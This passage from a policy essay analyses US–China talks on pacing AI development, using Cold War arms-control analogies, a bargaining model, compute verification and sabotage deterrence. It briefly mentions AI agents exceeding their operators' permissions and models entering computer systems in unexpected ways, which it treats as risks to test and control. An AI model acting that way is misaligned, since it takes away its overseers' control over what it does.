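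Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, so the presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange. No separate session of officials has been confirmed.

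War on the Rocks (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Neither measure restrains either country's AI development or has a means of verification. The article compares them with the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The hotline led to nuclear risk reduction centres, set up in 1987, whose work the two governments extended to cyber crises in 2013.

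Countries have never needed parity to agree on such measures. The superpowers set up the hotline in 1963, when the United States had about seven times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, but they did not limit those missiles until 1972. The Shenzhen meeting is therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits on AI while it is behind.

### What a lead can buy

Amodei thinks the American lead makes pacing possible. Qian quotes a passage from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, through tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

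Companies that slow down in this way can delay their own progress by only as much as their lead before they lose it. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese companies continue at the old American speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. If the Americans slow to three-quarters speed, it lasts 32 months. Either way, they delay their own progress by eight months in total, and then must speed up again, accept second place or persuade China to slow down too. This estimate would be somewhat too pessimistic if Chinese companies rely on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too.

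Amodei's plan does not need China's consent at first, so it is more like the American decision to stop at 1,054 ICBMs than like SALT. The Soviet Union agreed to nothing in return for that decision and had more ICBMs than the United States within a few years.

Qian doubts that Americans will ever consider the lead large enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the difficulty is more psychological than technical. People who fear losing to China pick out evidence that confirms the fear, and "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulation.

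Statements by American politicians support this. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Trump was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks with Beijing, though Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Confidence in a lead may therefore be enough for a president to approve talks, but far from enough for him to accept limits.

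The Cold War offers some support for both Qian and Amodei. Correcting the facts did not end the American ICBM build-up, which went on for years after satellite photographs had disproved the "missile gap". It ended while the United States was still ahead, because McNamara had a test of how large a force was enough. No one has proposed a comparable test for AI that both parties in Congress, or even a single administration, accept. A government that does not know how much a lead is worth may have reasons beyond anxiety to want a bigger one.

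### China's objection to second place

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI development if it puts China permanently in second place. If they are right, a joint slowdown is hardest to negotiate when the American lead is largest, which is also the best time for the United States to slow down unilaterally.

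Chinese commentators have said much the same, more angrily. The experts Qi interviewed in September 2026 thought the American companies calling for a slowdown and the officials rejecting one both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

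A state newspaper chose to print these opinions, but the government's own language was milder. Asked about the proposed slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper AI governance. He called on all parties to develop the technology openly, but did not rule out limits.

The charge of containment has some basis. Amodei proposed the slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), said the United States aimed to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. On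 his return, Trump said that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "whoever wins SI wins".

In October Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, told a conference in Shanghai that the United States and China should put aside their distrust and learn from Cold War arms control. A scholar at Fudan University, writing in Global Times, took the suggestion seriously but feared that Washington could use the language of arms control to write existing technological gaps into international rules. Soviet officials could have raised the same objection to Johnson's freeze. The scholar nevertheless suggested starting with measures that would not cap either country's capabilities, such as incident reports, emergency channels and tests of whether AI agents exceed the permissions their operators give them.

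According to the same article, the Cold War negotiations worked partly because both superpowers recognised a common interest in preventing human annihilation. This was necessary but cannot have been sufficient, because Khrushchev and Kennedy had that interest in 1963, when they agreed on the hotline and the test ban, and Moscow still refused a freeze the next year.

China has tolerated having a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the American one since the 1960s, but it has refused to sign a treaty that would keep it behind. Goldstein and Salib's word "permanently" is therefore important. Beijing might more readily accept a deal with an expiry date, like the Interim Agreement, or one that exempted the country that was behind until it reached an agreed level, although Washington would like either less.

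Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", which would hold back Chinese AI, in order to win a mutual agreement. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that Washington would give up the threat in return. In the bargaining model, such a threat works mainly by making waiting less attractive to the follower. A follower that could get 0.23 of the prize by signing now, and was sure of catching up, would wait unless the chance of ruin in the meantime exceeded 54 per cent. If throttling cut its chance of catching up to one in four, and it could still get 0.23 if it failed, it would sign now if the chance of ruin exceeded about 23 per cent.

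But throttling also makes the leader more likely to win, and so more demanding. The threat of throttling probably also weakens with time. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips that Washington still let it buy because it was building its own industry, and Trump conceded that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to supply them. Similarly, MIRVs were most useful to Nixon's government in bargaining before the Soviet Union had its own.

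### Whose fear matters

In the bargaining model, when the two governments disagree about the danger of the race, the leader's fear does more than the follower's to make a deal possible. The leader's fear matters even more if China will accept only equal terms. A follower that expects to lose more often than it wins prefers half the prize to a race, however dangerous it thinks the race is, so its fear doesn't affect whether it accepts equal terms. The leader prefers half the prize only if it thinks the chance of ruin is at least 1 − 0.5/*p*, where *p* is its chance of winning.

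| Leader's chance of winning the race | Chance of ruin that the leader must see before it accepts equal terms |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |

A leader that sees almost no danger will accept equality only when its lead is almost gone, which amounts to waiting for parity, but a frightened leader could accept it earlier.

The American government does not sound frightened. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements" that needed watching, and he has dismissed claims that AI could take over the world. The companies' leaders are more worried. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable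 than themselves. But presidents make treaties, so by the arithmetic above, the president's estimate of the danger has to change.

A frightened follower could make a deal easier only if it would accept less than half of the prize. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and puts the danger at 5 per cent, while the follower puts it at 40 per cent. The leader would accept any share of at least 76 per cent, and the follower would concede up to 88 per cent. A deal is possible, but it would leave the follower with 12 to 24 per cent, which looks much like the second place that Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse.

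The model leaves out one way in which the United States and China are already closer to parity than the superpowers were in 1946. Both have large data centres and advanced models, so they could slow the same activity on the same day, though one would be further ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that parity might have helped the Baruch Plan by letting the United States and the Soviet Union give up similar things at once.

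### Warning each other in advance

Unequal rivals may find it easier to promise to warn each other than to accept limits. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run (the long computation that produces a model) that used more than a set amount of computing power. The agreement would let both countries develop what they liked but prevent either from surprising the other.

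Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible under three conditions. Both countries must expect development to continue, neither can believe that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from reacting to a surprise in an emergency must outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If the leader believes its lead could become decisive and permanent, it has no reason to give warning, which would only help the other side respond. Two countries could meet the second condition without being equal, because it concerns how long a lead would last.

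These three conditions are hard to meet at present. Trump's remark that whoever wins at AI wins implies that one side can win the race for good. Amodei's concern that China would "pull ahead" is compatible with believing or doubting this, since a rival can take the lead without keeping it permanently.

The September channel falls well short of Daley's proposal. It covers incidents that have already happened, and the governments have not agreed on a threshold, an inspection body or even a definition. Under the proposal, each country's law would require AI companies and data-centre operators to keep records they could not secretly alter. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip counts and ask for access if something looked wrong.

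Daley mainly worries that solving one verification problem can make another worse. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors may ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they were doing. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and how a leading company organises its most valuable work. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in nuclear and conventional arms control. AI could sharpen it, because better tools for detecting a forbidden run would also help inspectors draw other conclusions from the same data, including data collected years earlier. Opponents at home could then use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more intrusive checks, as the Joint Chiefs did over MIRVs.

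Daley proposes a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the inspectors kept. Some chips might be able to prove cryptographically how much computation they had done without showing what it was for. The INF Treaty's negotiators solved a smaller version of this problem with their missile sensor. Daley says the idea that something similar would work for AI against a determined government is still conjecture.

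### Counting computing power

Negotiators in 1972 counted launchers because satellites could see them. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, and the buildings that house them use a great deal of electricity and cooling. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker treats chips as the natural thing for an AI treaty to track, and recommends that governments build an incomplete verification system early so they can close the gaps quickly once they want an agreement.

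The number of launchers was a good measure of strength until missiles carried several warheads. Computing power has a similar weakness as a measure of AI, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If they halved the requirement every year, then after three years a run at a fixed threshold would match one that takes eight times as much computation today. That increase is larger than the one from the Minuteman III, the first American ICBM with several warheads, which carried three.

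AI companies are also changing how they use computing power. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share will rise from about 5 to 55 per cent. A treaty drafted in 2024 to cover only very large pre-training runs would already apply to the wrong stage.

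Organisations can also use chips located in another country. The Commerce Department restricted rentals abroad because Chinese organisations could use advanced chips without owning any. An agreement that counted only the chips on each country's territory would miss this use, and a company could also divide a training run among several firms or countries. Daley therefore thinks a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. SALT needed only two governments, although third countries complicated even those talks, as in the argument over British and French submarines.

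A secret success in AI could also be worth more than a few hidden missile silos were in 1972. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the more a government could gain by cheating, the more certain detection has to be. If a government believes that one undeclared training run could give it a lasting monopoly, a system that catches most violations might not deter it from cheating.

### Sabotage and retaliation

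Assured retaliation let the superpowers accept unequal numbers of launchers, because a few hundred more changed little. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which more makes little difference. Daley also observes that the nuclear treaties rested on assured retaliation, and adds that a race that might end in a monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a substitute in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. The threat of attack would give each country reason not to try for a monopoly. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

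If the threat of sabotage were credible, it would make a deal easier in the model by reducing the leader's chance of winning. A leader whose chance fell from 80 to 60 per cent would accept equal terms once the risk of ruin reached 17 per cent, instead of 38 per cent. The threat could therefore partly substitute for parity, and the follower could make it without catching up.

But the threat of sabotage depends on knowing when a rival is close to dominance, and the current confusion over the size of the US lead suggests that governments would often be wrong. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which responds to an obvious attack, sabotage has to come before a danger that may never arrive. It would also be more likely to delay a project than to end it, since engineers who lost a data centre would still know what they had learned there. The threat would also make monitoring harder to accept, because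 an inventory of large data centres could be used as a list of targets. Soviet leaders had the same fear about the geologists Baruch wanted to send to their uranium mines.

### Leads of months, and companies

The SALT negotiators could count silos long before construction was finished, and still needed 30 months from the first meeting to the signing. If the American lead in AI is less than a year, the balance could reverse several times in a negotiation that long. A treaty that assigned each country a share based on the starting balance would probably be out of date before anyone signed it. Equal rules, such as the same threshold for declaring a training run, would survive such changes better than unequal ceilings. Short leads may also make Daley's conditions easier to meet, since a government that expects to lose its lead within months has less reason to count on a permanent one.

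Washington and Moscow owned the weapons they limited in 1972 and could order their builders to stop, whereas private companies own the leading American AI systems and the government still has only loose control over them. Six companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia) signed a pledge in late September 2026 to strengthen their internal oversight. On 3 December they told the White House that they would have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. They also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to publish a timetable for technical controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

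An agreement with China would eventually need things like auditors and internal records, so the pledge could be useful preparation. But it concerns how safely companies develop their models and does not limit how fast. The auditors will answer to the companies or to Washington, and Beijing could not check their work. China would need equivalent arrangements at home, and Daley assumes that national law would bind the companies in both countries. Until it does, an American president could promise Xi a slowdown only on behalf of competing firms, and Ma Jihua's prediction that no company will actually slow down applies to American firms as much as to Chinese ones.
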